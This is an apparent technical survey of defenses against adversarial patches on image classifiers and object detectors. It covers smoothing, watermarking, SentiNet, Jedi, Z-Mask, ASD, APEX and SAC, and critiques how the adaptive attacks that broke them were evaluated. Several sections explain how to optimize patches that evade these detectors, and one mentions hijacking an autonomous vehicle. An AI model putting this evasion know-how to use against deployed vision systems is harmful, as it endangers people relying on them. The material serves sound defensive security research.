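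Naseer and colleagues reported impressive results for smoothing against LaVAN on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using Inception v3, a standard classifier. They placed the patches at random along the image borders and ran the attack for up to 1,000 steps toward a random wrong label. Without a defense, accuracy was 75.6% on clean images and fell to 11.0%, 2.8% and 0.8% with patches 42, 52 and 60 pixels wide. With smoothing, it was 71.1% on clean images and 70.9%, 69.8% and 69.4% under attack. Weaker smoothing ($\lambda=1.5$) raised clean accuracy by less than two points but let accuracy fall to 55.7% with the largest patch.

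Local gradient smoothing did worse in later static tests. Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023), in *Jujutsu*, attacked the ResNet-50 classifier with universal patches covering 5% to 7% of the image. Smoothing kept 53.9% accuracy and had a false positive rate of 12.1% on clean images.

In the same 2018 experiments, watermarking was more accurate on images carrying a 42-by-42 patch (67.7%) than on clean images (52.8%). Chiang and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with 5-by-5 patches, where accuracy was 59.3% on attacked images and 45.3% on clean ones. They explain that watermarking always removes a region, which is probably the patch if there is one and otherwise part of the object that the classifier needs to see.

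These numbers alone show that the static attacks were far from the strongest possible. An attacker can always leave the image unchanged by copying the original pixels into the patch area, so true robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

### The claim to withstand BPDA

Naseer and colleagues knew that BPDA had beaten many defenses that transform the input, and they tested theirs against it. They placed a 42-by-42 patch on each of 1,000 ImageNet images. The attack replaced each defense with the identity function when computing gradients. They used the same target label, patch location and number of steps for every defense.

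The attack succeeded 88% of the time with no defense, 18% against smoothing and 25.6% against watermarking. Other defenses did little. The attack succeeded 73.3% of the time against JPEG compression, 75% against a median filter and 83% against reducing the number of color levels. Naseer and colleagues concluded that smoothing was by far the most resistant to BPDA when the attacker can change only a small region. They argued that smoothing pushes the noise inside the patch close to zero, which leaves BPDA little room to search.

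### The 2020 attacks

Chiang and colleagues tried to keep their test close to the original ones. They attacked smoothing on Inception v3 and watermarking on VGG-19, the models used for the original claims, and allowed patches only in the corners of the image. They first ran the iterative attack IFGSM against the undefended models to check that they could reproduce the published robustness.

The published results could mostly be reproduced. With the smallest patch, watermarking scored 56%, compared with Hayes's 63%. Smoothing scored 78%, compared with the 70.9% that Naseer and colleagues had reported. That 78% is higher than the 71.1% their defended model had scored on clean images, so the two teams probably used different samples of images.

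The adaptive attacks then included each defense in the optimization. The attack on watermarking used BPDA, treating the defense as the identity in the backward pass, and the attack on smoothing backpropagated through the smoothing formula. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet.

| Defense | Attack | 42×42 patch | 52×52 patch | 60×60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | Static | 78% | 75% | 71% |
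| Smoothing | Adaptive | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Watermarking | Static | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Watermarking | Adaptive | 13% | 8% | 5% |

For comparison, the undefended Inception v3 in the 2018 experiments scored 11.0%, 2.8% and 0.8% at these patch sizes. The comparison is rough because the attack and images were different, but it suggests that smoothing added only two or three percentage points once the attacker accounted for it.

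Chiang and colleagues also ran smaller tests, averaged over three small networks and 400 images, in which the patch could go anywhere, even on top of the object. On CIFAR-10 with 5-by-5 patches, accuracy under attack was 0.4% without a defense. Smoothing raised it to 22.1% under the static attack, but only to 0.5% under the adaptive attack. With watermarking, accuracy fell from 59.3% under the static attack to 15.6% under the adaptive one. Although 15.6% is well above the undefended score, it is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and it is lower than the 24.9% that their certified classifier guaranteed.

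With patches of only 2 by 2 pixels, both defenses scored lower than the undefended network. On CIFAR-10, the undefended network scored 25.4%, smoothing 24.2%, and watermarking 20.2%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the undefended networks scored 80.1%. Smoothing scored 90.0% under the static attack but only 60.7% under the adaptive one, so it introduced a weakness that the undefended networks did not have.

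If anything, these small tests favored the defenses. Both defenses depend heavily on settings such as $\lambda$ and the thresholds, and neither original paper explained how to choose them for new images. Chiang and colleagues tuned them by trial and error and reported only cases where a defense did reasonably well against the static attack.

It is less obvious why the identity was enough against watermarking, because identity BPDA left the attacker stuck in the previous section's two-pixel example, where the defense kept erasing the pixel. The likely reason, judging by Hayes's results, is that watermarking reacts to how strongly the patch influences the classifier, and an attacker who wants any wrong label needs only enough influence to change the label. Some patches therefore succeed before they are influential enough for the defense to remove them.

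### Why the earlier BPDA test missed this

The identity is a poor substitute for smoothing inside a high-contrast patch, where the defense returns something close to black.

The two-pixel example shows what goes wrong. Pixel $a$ is still 0.2, and the score is still three times the value of $b$ after processing. Suppose the defense has flagged the window and that $g$ is simply the difference between the two pixels. For values of $b$ above 0.2, the score is

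$$3b\,\big(1-2.3\,(b-0.2)\big)$$

until the bracket reaches zero, at about $b=0.63$, after which the defense turns the pixel black.

At $b=0.6$ the score is 0.14. The identity gives a gradient of $+3$, so the attacker raises $b$, the defense darkens the pixel further, and the score falls to zero. The true gradient there is $-3.9$, and an attacker who follows it lowers $b$ to about 0.32, where the score is 0.70. The identity gradient includes the model's gain from a brighter pixel but omits the extra darkening that the defense applies as contrast increases.

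The window selection and thresholding in local gradient smoothing cannot be differentiated, but the pixels inside a flagged window are still a smooth function of the patch, so they have a true gradient. Chiang and colleagues found that this gradient was enough for the attack to work. Watermarking's hard mask provides no such gradient, so they needed a substitute there.

Direct backpropagation can also get stuck, as in the example, where the true gradient is zero once $b$ exceeds 0.63. Scheurer and colleagues later had to work around this clipping problem. In a real patch, some pixels usually stay below the clipping point, so the attack can still make progress.

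Naseer and colleagues also counted success in a way that made their defense look stronger. Their attack succeeded only if the classifier gave one particular wrong label, so an 18% success rate doesn't mean the classifier was right on the other 82% of images. Chiang and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success.

Local gradient smoothing also leaves attackers room to search. It limits the noisy patches that attacks on undefended models tend to produce, but it doesn't alter windows whose average image gradient is 0.1 or less, so attackers can still use patches with more gradual changes.

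### A test in which BPDA cost smoothing little

In *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*, Chen and Wei (2023) also found smoothing fairly resistant to BPDA. They reported that the attack lowered smoothing's accuracy by about seven percentage points. They had included watermarking and smoothing as comparisons for their own defense, a network that finds the patch and paints over it.

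Their test used ResNet-50 on GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes, with patches covering 5% of the image. They ran two attacks, Brown and colleagues' method and LaVAN, and combined each with BPDA. They also ran static versions, once with a universal patch for all images and once with a separate patch for each image. Each cell in the table gives accuracy under Brown and colleagues' method first, then under LaVAN.

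| Defense | Static, universal patch | Static, one patch per image | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% / 50.8% | 2.4% / 2.6% | 4.4% / 8.8% |
| Watermarking | 80.3% / 80.1% | 79.9% / 67.9% | 5.0% / 15.0% |
| Smoothing | 83.6% / 85.3% | 82.4% / 85.3% | 77.4% / 68.5% |

The seven-point figure roughly matches the drop from 83.6% to 77.4% under Brown and colleagues' method. Under LaVAN, the result for smoothing fell about 17 points, from 85.3% to 68.5%.

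The comparison also has a baseline problem, because the undefended scores fell from 45.1% and 50.8% to 4.4% and 8.8% in the BPDA test. BPDA has nothing to approximate when there is no defense, so it should have left those scores unchanged. The BPDA test must have used a stronger underlying attack than the universal patches, and the undefended scores suggest that it made a separate patch for each image. Compared with the static test that also used a separate patch for each image, smoothing lost 5 points under one attack and 17 under the other.

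Even so, smoothing kept far more accuracy than it did under Chiang and colleagues' attack. Part of the difference may come from the images, since pushing a traffic sign into one of 42 wrong classes is probably harder than finding a wrong answer among 999. The backward pass may matter more. Chen and Wei do not state which substitute they used for it, but accuracy with watermarking fell to 5% and 15%, close to what Chiang and colleagues achieved with the identity. If Chen and Wei also used the identity against smoothing, they repeated the mismatch in Naseer and colleagues' test.

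Two teams ran "BPDA" against smoothing and found the defense fairly strong, while the attack that broke it followed the gradient of the smoothing formula itself. The name BPDA doesn't specify which substitute supplies the gradient, how many steps the attack takes or whether any wrong label counts, and each of these can change the result a great deal. A high score against one version of BPDA therefore does not outweigh a low score against a better attack. Only a direct attack on the traffic-sign classifier would show how much of the 68.5% is real.

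### Smoothing, JPEG compression and spatial smoothing on object detectors

Liu and colleagues also tested local gradient smoothing on object detectors, using windows of 30 by 30 pixels. It was one of three simpler image-processing methods they compared with their own patch-finding network.

Another was JPEG compression, which splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mix of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern. The rounding removes much of the fine detail, and a lower quality setting removes more. Liu and colleagues used a quality setting of 50.

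Spatial smoothing replaces each pixel with a value computed from its neighborhood, usually the median. The defense used a window of 3 by 3 pixels. Smoothing removes a single odd pixel because the median falls among the values of its eight neighbors. In the middle of a large patch, however, the attacker controls all nine pixels in the window and only has to make the pattern coarse enough to survive smoothing.

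Researchers had first proposed JPEG compression and spatial smoothing as defenses against slight changes to the whole image. Both defenses had already looked weak against patches on classifiers. In Naseer and colleagues' static test with a 42-by-42 patch, JPEG at quality 30 scored 45.0%, although a 3-by-3 median filter reached 63.9%.

Liu and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN on COCO photographs, running every test three times with different, randomly chosen patch locations. Their adaptive attack used BPDA with the identity against all three defenses. The table gives mAP for 100-by-100-pixel patches.

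| Defense | Clean images | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| Spatial smoothing | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 |

Under the static attack, each defense recovered more than 20 points. Under the adaptive attack, those gains fell to 3.6 points for JPEG compression, 3.1 for spatial smoothing and 1.5 for local gradient smoothing. Scores varied by between half a point and one point from run to run, so the 1.5-point gain is barely distinguishable from zero. All three defenses also lowered the score on clean images, local gradient smoothing by more than six points. The pattern was the same with patches of 75 and 125 pixels.

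On xView, a collection of overhead images, local gradient smoothing did even worse. It cut the detector's score on clean images from 27.2 to 19.1. With 100-by-100 patches, the defended detector scored 9.8 under the static attack and 5.4 under the adaptive one, while the undefended detector scored 5.3. Overhead images contain a lot of fine detail, and the defense probably darkened much of it along with the patch.

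The identity substitute worked much better here than in Naseer and colleagues' test, even against smoothing, so a poor substitute cannot fully explain the 18% success rate in 2018. Liu and colleagues' attack raised the detector's entire loss, so any kind of error helped it, while the attack on the classifier had to reach one chosen label with a much smaller patch. The substitute and the goal probably both mattered. The identity is a good match for JPEG compression, and the 2018 test of that defense was already realistic.

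### What happened to the claim

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes local gradient smoothing as the most resistant to BPDA among the defenses against localized attacks, although an earlier attack had refuted this claim. A reader who relied on the survey could think smoothing had already passed a strong adaptive test.

Engineers still have reason to consider smoothing because it is fast. *Beyond Crash* (2026) tested it against JackZebra, an attack that uses patches to hijack an autonomous vehicle, partly because several other patch defenses would have added too much delay. The researchers smoothed each camera frame before passing it to the driving model and ran the attack on 14 routes, each with one intersection, using the same attack settings as in their tests without a defense. Smoothing weakened the attack only slightly, near the end of long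 routes, and did not prevent the hijacking. Even after smoothing, the image gradient in the patch was 10.3 times as large as in the surrounding background.

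## Defenses that look for a telltale property of patches

Watermarking and local gradient smoothing each relied on one property of patches, and attackers found patches with less of it. Later defenses looked instead at the image region behind the network's decision, the randomness of the pixels, very large values inside the network, or contrast at several scales. Many of their designers also tested patches made to avoid the property, and reported that these lost most of their effect. If that always held, every patch would be either easy to detect or harmless.

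### How SentiNet finds a patch

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) is a detector for universal patches, which have to change the label of many different images. If the defender cuts such a patch out of one image and pastes it onto others, it should change their labels too, which an ordinary object rarely does.

To find the region to cut out, SentiNet uses Grad-CAM, a tool for explaining which part of an image led a classifier to its answer. The late layers of a convolutional network hold a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which responds to one kind of pattern. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of map $k$ in grid cell $(i,j)$, $Z$ the number of cells and $y^c$ the network's score for class $c$. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight, which is the average gradient of the score over all cells. It then adds up the weighted maps and drops negative values:

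$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad G^c_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Suppose two maps have weights 0.5 and −0.25. A cell where their values are 4 and 0 gets a heat of 2, and a cell where their values are 1 and 2 gets a heat of 0. These heat values form a heatmap when enlarged to the size of the image. SentiNet keeps the areas where the heat is more than 15% of the maximum.

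The areas highlighted in a heatmap may include real objects as well as a patch. SentiNet therefore classifies separate segments of the image, takes the two most confident labels other than the main one, and subtracts their heatmaps from the main label's. It pastes the remaining region onto 100 clean images and counts how many the classifier then gives the main label. A large region could cause errors just by covering objects, so SentiNet repeats the test with random noise in the same shape and records the classifier's confidence. A patch changes the label of many images, even though noise of the same shape leaves the classifier confident.

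Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on VGG-16 with the toaster patch, which covered about 25% of each image, using 400 ImageNet pictures. The patch fooled the classifier on 338 of them, and SentiNet detected 333 of those while flagging 4.8% of clean images. In video of a printed patch beside a banana, it flagged 93.7% of the frames.

### The designers' attacks on the heatmap

Grad-CAM is differentiable, so an attacker can optimize against it directly. Chou and colleagues first changed pixels across the whole image and could produce almost any heatmap they wanted, but a patch attacker can't alter the whole image. They then changed only a small region and tried to make the heat appear elsewhere, but it stayed close to the altered pixels.

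In the third attack, Chou and colleagues tried to reduce the patch's Grad-CAM heat. They first took a finished patch and minimized only the Grad-CAM output. As expected, the patch's success rate fell along with its heat, because nothing in the objective preserved the attack. They then optimized for both goals, with weight $\alpha$ on the wrong label and $1-\alpha$ on low heat. For each value of $\alpha$, they made 40 universal patches and put each on 100 images. They counted a patch as hidden if Grad-CAM's region overlapped less than half of it. At the best $\alpha$, about 10% of attempts on average both fooled the model and stayed hidden, and they concluded that lowering the heat directly weakens the attack.

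The 10% is an average over 40 patches, and a real attacker would print the best one.

### A patch that Grad-CAM does not highlight

In the same year, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They minimized

$$\ell_{ce}(\tilde{x};t)+\lambda\sum_{ij}\big(\hat{G}^t(\tilde{x})\odot m\big)_{ij}$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the image with the patch on it, $t$ is the label the attacker wants and $\ell_{ce}$ is the cross-entropy for that label. The mask $m$ is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. $\hat{G}^t$ is the Grad-CAM heatmap rescaled to add up to 1, so the second term is the share of the total heat that falls on the patch.

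They placed a 64-by-64 patch in the top-left corner of each 224-by-224 image, where it usually missed the main object. The patch covered 8.2% of the image, so an evenly spread heatmap would put 8.2% of its heat there. For each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, they picked a random wrong label and ran 750 steps with $\lambda=0.05$. They repeated the test on 5,000 images with two other networks, placing the patch in the top-right corner, and on a different dataset with GAIN, a network trained to give more accurate heatmaps.

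| Network | Reached chosen label, ordinary patch | Reached chosen label, heat-hiding patch | Heat on ordinary patch | Heat on heat-hiding patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 99.98% | 77.88% | 76.26% | 6.80% |
| ResNet-34 | 100.0% | 90.3% | 61.9% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9% | 93.6% | 71.3% | 5.3% |
| GAIN | 94.34% | 94.70% | 37.90% | 3.2% |

Hiding the heat lowered the attack's success rate by 22 points on VGG19 when the attacker wanted a specific wrong label, but did not lower it on GAIN. When any wrong label would do, the attack on VGG19 was just as effective with the heat hidden: 0.05% of images kept their original label, compared with 0.06% under the ordinary patch, while the heat on the patch fell from 50.87% to 2.61%.

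The results disagree partly because the attackers had different tasks. Chou and colleagues used Brown and colleagues' method, which makes one patch work on many images and in many positions. Subramanya and colleagues mostly made a new patch for each image in a fixed corner, which is much easier. Universality alone does not explain the gap, though, because Subramanya and colleagues also made one universal patch for each of 20 labels on GAIN. These patches produced the chosen label on 94% of images on average, with one much lower result (34.3% for "cow"), and none drew more than 3.7% of the heat.

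The two objectives also differed. Chou and colleagues lowered the patch's heat directly, while the other objective was based on the patch's share of the heat. That loss also improves when other areas get hotter, which can hide a patch because SentiNet's 15% cutoff is relative to the hottest point.

Subramanya and colleagues did not attack SentiNet, and a low score on their measure does not necessarily mean that a patch would evade it. Their patch had 6.80% of the heat on 8.2% of the area, so it was about 83% as hot as the average pixel, which could easily be above SentiNet's threshold of 15% of the maximum. On the other hand, a patch made for a single image may not fool the model on the other images SentiNet pastes it onto, so SentiNet might miss it even with a perfect mask. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that such patches may be a problem for their method.

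The more basic disagreement is about what a heatmap measures. Chou and colleagues took their result as a sign that Grad-CAM captures something inherent in a working patch. Subramanya and colleagues point out that their attacker controls only the patch, so the patch must cause the wrong label, and a heatmap that leaves it out is wrong.

The formula allows such errors because it gives a map the same weight in every cell. For example, if there is one map with two cells and the score is $2A_1-2A_2$, the gradients are 2 and −2, their average is 0, and the heat is 0 everywhere. Yet a patch that raises $A_1$ by 5 adds 10 to the score. VGG19's last layers can treat cells differently in this way. ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 average each map over all cells before scoring, so their heat, before Grad-CAM drops negative values, adds up to the score apart from a constant. A patch on those networks has to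 raise the maps in cells away from its own position, which it can do because each late cell responds to a large part of the image.

Jujutsu, a detector by Chen and colleagues, also relies on saliency maps. They knew that attackers can manipulate these maps, but they considered the earlier attacks different because those changed the whole image rather than one region, as a patch does. Subramanya and colleagues had already shown that changing one region can be enough to manipulate a saliency map.

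### Entropy

A different idea ignores the network and looks only at the pixels. Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, reasoned that neighboring parts of a natural photograph help predict each other, while an optimized patch packs a lot of information into a small space. They measured this with Shannon entropy,

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log_2 p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the share of pixels in a window that have the value $v$. A window of one flat color has an entropy of 0 bits. If all 256 gray levels are equally common, it has 8.

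Patches in their sample had a mean entropy at least 30% higher than that of natural images, with a slight overlap between the two groups. They also tracked a patch's entropy while optimizing it with Brown and colleagues' method. The patch started as a uniform image, and its entropy soon passed the average for natural images and came close to that of random noise.

Jedi slides a window across the image, computes the entropy at each position and keeps the windows above a threshold:

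$$\text{threshold}=\mu_{clean}+(w_{tolerance}+w_{image})\,\sigma_{clean}$$

Here $\mu_{clean}$ and $\sigma_{clean}$ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in clean images. The first weight sets how cautious the defense is, and the second varies with the image being checked. If clean windows average 4 bits with a standard deviation of 1, and the weights add up to 1.5, the threshold is 5.5 bits. Jedi then discards scattered windows, which usually come from ordinary edges. A small network (an autoencoder) trained on patch shapes expands the remaining fragments into a full mask, and Jedi fills the masked area with colors from its surroundings.

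A patch counted as located if Jedi's mask overlapped it by more than 50%. Jedi located 87.2% of LaVAN patches on ImageNet, and 90.7% and 93.5% of the patches in two other tests. It located 38.8% of naturalistic patches, which an image generator makes to resemble ordinary pictures, while local gradient smoothing located 73.1%. The 90% average detection rate in the paper's abstract matches the average of the first three results without the fourth.

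Tarchoun and colleagues built an adaptive attack that limited the patch's entropy during optimization. The low-entropy patches escaped detection but lost much of their effect, and the researchers concluded that entropy is an effective way to tell patches from harmless images.

The evidence for that conclusion is incomplete. Entropy rises during an ordinary attack, but that attack has no constraint on entropy, so the rise doesn't show that a working patch needs high entropy. Entropy also depends only on how common each pixel value is, not on where the pixels are. A patch with 16 gray levels has at most 4 bits of entropy, which is below the lowest fixed threshold that Tarchoun and colleagues tried (5.00), but its pixels can still form any pattern. Patches with few levels can also still work. In Naseer and colleagues' BPDA test, the attack succeeded 83% of the time against a defense that reduced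 the number of color levels.

Naturalistic patches are a further problem for the claim. In *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, Wang, Ni and colleagues ran Jedi on three kinds, all made without knowledge of the defense. Jedi located only 5% to 8% of them, compared with 48% of the patches from AdvPatch, an attack that hides people from detectors and puts no limit on how natural the patch looks. The naturalistic patches also did more damage, cutting the mAP of an undefended YOLOv3 detector to between 15.67 and 23.29, while AdvPatch cut it to 38.51. The comparison is rough because patch sizes and positions may differ between these attacks, but it doesn't support the idea that a patch must look random to be strong.

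### Over-large activations

*Defending from Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks through Internal Over-Activation Analysis* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2023) introduces Z-Mask, which looks for patches in the network's internal values, or activations. A patch has to outweigh everything else in the picture, so activations should be unusually large where the patch is. Z-Mask measures this with a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a value exceeds the average. If a layer's activations average 1 with a standard deviation of 2, an activation of 9 has a z-score of 4. The defense finds connected areas of high scores in both early and late layers, combines them using several thresholds and masks the matching pixels.

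Rossolini and colleagues tested Z-Mask against digital and printed patches on object detection and on semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel. They report that it also remained robust against attackers who knew about it.

*Saliuitl* (Victorica, 2025), a more recent defense in this family, applies a set of thresholds to the feature maps and looks at the shapes that result. An attacker can stay just below a single threshold, as in the two-pixel example at 0.7, but this is harder with several. Compared with other recent defenses at the same rate of lost correct predictions, Saliuitl recovered up to 97.81 percentage points more attacked images in classification and up to 42.63 more in object detection. Victorica describes it as robust to white-box adaptive attacks by design, but a white-box attacker knows the thresholds and can add a penalty for each.

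Large activations may be closer to necessary for a patch attack than high entropy is, because the network's output depends on them directly. But a patch can spread its influence over many moderately raised values instead of a few extreme ones. How much harder this makes the attack depends on how many cells the patch can reach.

### Wavelet amplitude

Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD) looks for strong contrast at several scales. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, use a wavelet transform, which splits an image into a coarser version and the detail lost in coarsening, then repeats the split on the coarser version. For a block with pixels $a$ and $b$ on top and $c$ and $d$ below, the simplest version gives

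$$D^h=\tfrac12(b+d-a-c),\quad D^v=\tfrac12(c+d-a-b),\quad D^d=\tfrac12(a+d-b-c),\quad A=\tfrac12(a+b+c+d)$$

The three $D$ values hold the detail, and $A$ is the input to the next level. The amplitude is the square root of the sum of the squared $D$ values. Vertical stripes of 0 and 1 have an amplitude of 1, and stripes of 0.45 and 0.55 have an amplitude of 0.1.

ASD converts the image to grayscale, computes amplitudes at three levels and averages each amplitude with its neighbors. It flags an area if the amplitude exceeds $2^{i-1}\theta$ at any level $i$, with $\theta=0.17$. The threshold doubles with each level because $A$ does. ASD then blurs the flagged areas and runs the detector. It does this using zero, one, two and three levels and merges the detected boxes, because a small person's outline can look like a patch at a coarse level.

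Zhang and colleagues tested ASD with Faster R-CNN on photographs of people, using a universal patch that hides anyone who carries it. They ran three adaptive attacks:

- The direct attack computes gradients through the detector and the blurring. Blurring is smooth, so the gradient passes through it, but the hard threshold gives no hint of how to avoid being flagged.
- The penalty attack adds a loss term that lowers all the detail values, with a weight of 1.
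- The range attack limits every pixel in the patch to between 0.415 and 0.585, a band whose width is exactly $\theta$.

They ran each attack on a standard detector and on one that other researchers had adversarially trained to resist changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The table gives AP50, which was about 96 for both detectors on clean images.

| Defense and attack | Standard detector | Adversarially trained detector |
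|---|---|---|
| No ASD, attacked | 36.99 | 55.46 |
| ASD, static attack | 83.75 | 93.21 |
| ASD, direct attack | 71.68 | 90.04 |
| ASD, penalty attack | 71.85 | 88.00 |
| ASD, range attack | 58.78 | 92.71 |

Of the three attacks, the one that worked best on the standard detector worked worst on the trained one. It used a faint patch. Faint patterns can fool a standard detector without being flagged by ASD, but the trained detector resists them, and the patch lowered its performance by only about three points. A patch needs more contrast to fool the trained detector, which makes ASD more likely to flag it. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that patches made for the trained detector had higher amplitudes than natural image patches at all six levels they measured.

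### Low amplitude and small changes

Zhang and colleagues give a general reason for combining the two defenses. They argue that an attacker who keeps the amplitude low enough to escape ASD can make only small changes to the pixels, which adversarial training defends against. They prove that if no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, the amplitude at level $i$ is at most $2^i\epsilon$. This shows that small changes have low amplitude, but their argument depends on the converse, that low amplitude implies small changes.

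That reverse claim is false. As the paper notes, a constant area has no detail, so shifting a whole region by 0.5, about 16 times 8/255, adds no amplitude inside it. Gradual changes can pass too. If brightness rises by 0.04 per pixel, the amplitudes at the three levels are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.64, all below ASD's limits of 0.17, 0.34 and 0.68. Such a patch can go from black to white in 25 pixels without being flagged. ASD also works on a gray version of the image, so it cannot detect a pattern of different colors with equal brightness.

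Even the range attack goes beyond what the detector was trained for. Its pixels differ from plain gray by up to 0.085, or about 22/255. A patch also replaces the pixels beneath it, so a gray patch on a white shirt changes them by roughly half the full range.

The combined defense's good scores are therefore experimental results, not backed by a proof. The three attacks also leave much of this gap unexplored. The range attack excludes both gradual shading over the full range and strong colors of equal brightness. The penalty attack allows both but penalizes all detail, even detail far below the limit, which is the mistake that left the two-pixel attacker stuck earlier. A better penalty would apply only to the excess over each level's limit, but it is not known whether this would push the trained detector far below 88.00.

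Lowering ASD's threshold does not close the gap. With $\theta=0.05$ the combined defense scored 71.21 against the same patch attack, probably because it blurred too much of the ordinary scene.

### When hiding the property has to cost the attacker

Simple arithmetic sometimes shows that a defense must weaken an attack. Suppose a network scores a class by averaging 49 cells, a patch can affect only 4 of them, and the defense erases any cell with a value above 10. The patch can then add at most $40/49$, or about 0.8, to the score of a wrong class. If the right class still leads by 2 without those 4 cells, no patch can make the wrong class win. Some certified defenses use bounds like this one. The bound fails for most standard networks because their late cells respond to large parts of the image, so a patch can affect nearly all of them.

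SentiNet's pasting test also has an argument behind it. A universal patch must work on other images, and the test checks this, so a patch that fails is not very universal. The argument does not cover Grad-CAM, which has to find the patch first, or attackers who make a new patch for each image. Chou and colleagues also found that a partly transparent patch covering more than 35% of the image could stay below their detection threshold and still succeed 90% of the time. They did not attack the step that proposes other labels, and judged that such an attack would be very hard to build.

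The evidence for Jedi and for SentiNet's heatmap comes instead from searches that failed to find a patch that was both hidden and strong. Like any other attack, such a search gives an upper bound on robustness, and how tight that bound is depends on how good the search was.

ASD's own results show how far a search can fall short. On the standard detector, AP50 was 58.78 under the range attack and 71.68 under the direct attack. The direct attack had the same knowledge and could produce every patch the range attack could, and more, so it missed a patch at least 12.9 points stronger than the one it found. If Zhang and colleagues had stopped after two attacks, they could have reported that a patch loses most of its effect when the attacker accounts for ASD.

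A patch can also lose some strength and still work. Keeping the patch within the pixel range weakened the attack, raising the standard detector's score from 36.99 to 58.78, but that was still well below the 96.34 the detector scored on clean images with ASD. A weaker patch may be enough for an attacker who needs only one wrong label or one missed person.

Attackers can also make up for a weaker pattern by covering more area. AdvCaT covers all of a person's clothing with a camouflage pattern that uses only four colors, which keeps its amplitude low. It cut the standard detector's AP50 to 0.32 without a defense and to 4.71 with ASD. The combined defense scored 54.64 against AdvCaT, the defense's lowest result in any test with Faster R-CNN. These results show that low amplitude alone does not prevent a strong attack, but they do not refute ASD's claims about patches, because a suit of camouflage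 is not a small patch.

### APEX and its adaptive test

A defense that checks several properties should be harder to evade, since a patch that hides one may expose another. APEX, which Wang and colleagues presented at USENIX Security 2026, works in three stages.

1. It runs the object detector with a very low confidence threshold (0.1) and searches only inside the resulting boxes. The assumption is that a patch pushes a person's score below the usual threshold of about 0.5 but not below 0.1.
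2. Within each box it computes two heatmaps. One blurs the image and measures the mutual information between neighboring blocks, meaning how much the pixels of one block reveal about those of the next, and weights the result by local entropy. The other looks for abrupt changes in edges. APEX adds the two, keeps the top 15% of pixels and uses a general segmentation model to turn them into clean outlines.
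3. An image-restoration network fills in the outlined areas.

APEX did well against static patches. On YOLOv3, it raised mAP from 38.51 to 90.23 under AdvPatch and from 15.67 to 76.84 under LAP, a naturalistic attack. It was less precise on images of abstract paintings with digitally added patches, where its false positive rate was 27.52%, because brushwork can resemble a patch.

Wang and colleagues tested APEX against three adaptive attacks, which added one or both of two terms to AdvPatch's loss. One term was the number of boxes whose confidence exceeds a threshold, to leave APEX with nowhere to search. The other was the difference, after blurring, between the patch and a ring around it in average color and in the spread of colors. They trained each patch for 500 epochs on the detector YOLOv2. APEX restored average precision to slightly below its level under the ordinary attack, which they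 described as partial robustness. They argued that added loss terms can reduce a patch's statistical anomalies but cannot remove them entirely.

This is the usual claim that evasion weakens an attack, and this test gives it little support. The first term is a count that changes only when a box crosses the threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and, as written, it cannot guide the attacker's optimization. The third attack has the same problem. Wang and colleagues call the second term a mutual information loss, but it compares only averages and spreads. Two blocks of unrelated noise can have the same average and spread and share no information, so a patch could satisfy this term perfectly and APEX could still detect it.

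No loss term targets the edge heatmap, although Wang and colleagues list it among the parts an attacker should disrupt. The attacks also changed only the loss, so the function the attacker optimized did not include $D$, APEX's masking and restoration.

The low-confidence boxes would be an obvious first target. Earlier attackers only needed to push confidence below about 0.5, so their patches are weak evidence of how low a determined attacker can go. But beating this stage alone might not be enough. When Wang and colleagues removed it, mAP on Faster R-CNN against ordinary patches fell only from 88.46 to 82.59. Without the blur heatmap it fell to 71.36, so an attacker would probably gain more from a faithful, differentiable version of the mutual information measure.

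Wang and colleagues also consider the extra computation a burden on the attacker. Each epoch took 18 seconds with the original loss and 50 seconds with both new terms. Over 500 epochs, that is about seven hours instead of two and a half, but the attacker can print and reuse the resulting patch.

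## Defenses that train a network to find the patch

A defense can use a fixed rule to find patches, such as "patches have high contrast", but an attacker can then search for a patch that breaks the rule. Several teams instead collected images containing patches, labeled each patch's location, and trained a neural network to find the patches. The network learns which properties distinguish a patch, and the designer can also train it on patches made to evade it. But because the patch finder is itself a neural network, an attacker can optimize a patch against it, just as against a classifier.

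Segment and Complete (SAC), by Liu and colleagues, is the main example of a defense that trains a network to find the patch. In its designers' own adaptive test, SAC lost only one point, while the simpler image-processing defenses lost nearly all their gains.

### How SAC finds and removes a patch

SAC leaves the object detector unchanged. It uses a neural network called a U-Net to estimate the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch, and marks the pixels above 0.5. A step called shape completion then enlarges the marked area into whole squares. SAC paints that area black and passes the image to the detector.

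Liu and colleagues trained the U-Net in two rounds. For the first, they attacked Faster R-CNN to make 55,000 images, each with a 100-by-100 patch, and kept these images fixed. They used a per-pixel cross-entropy loss and replaced 30% of the images with clean versions so that the network would learn to leave ordinary pictures alone.

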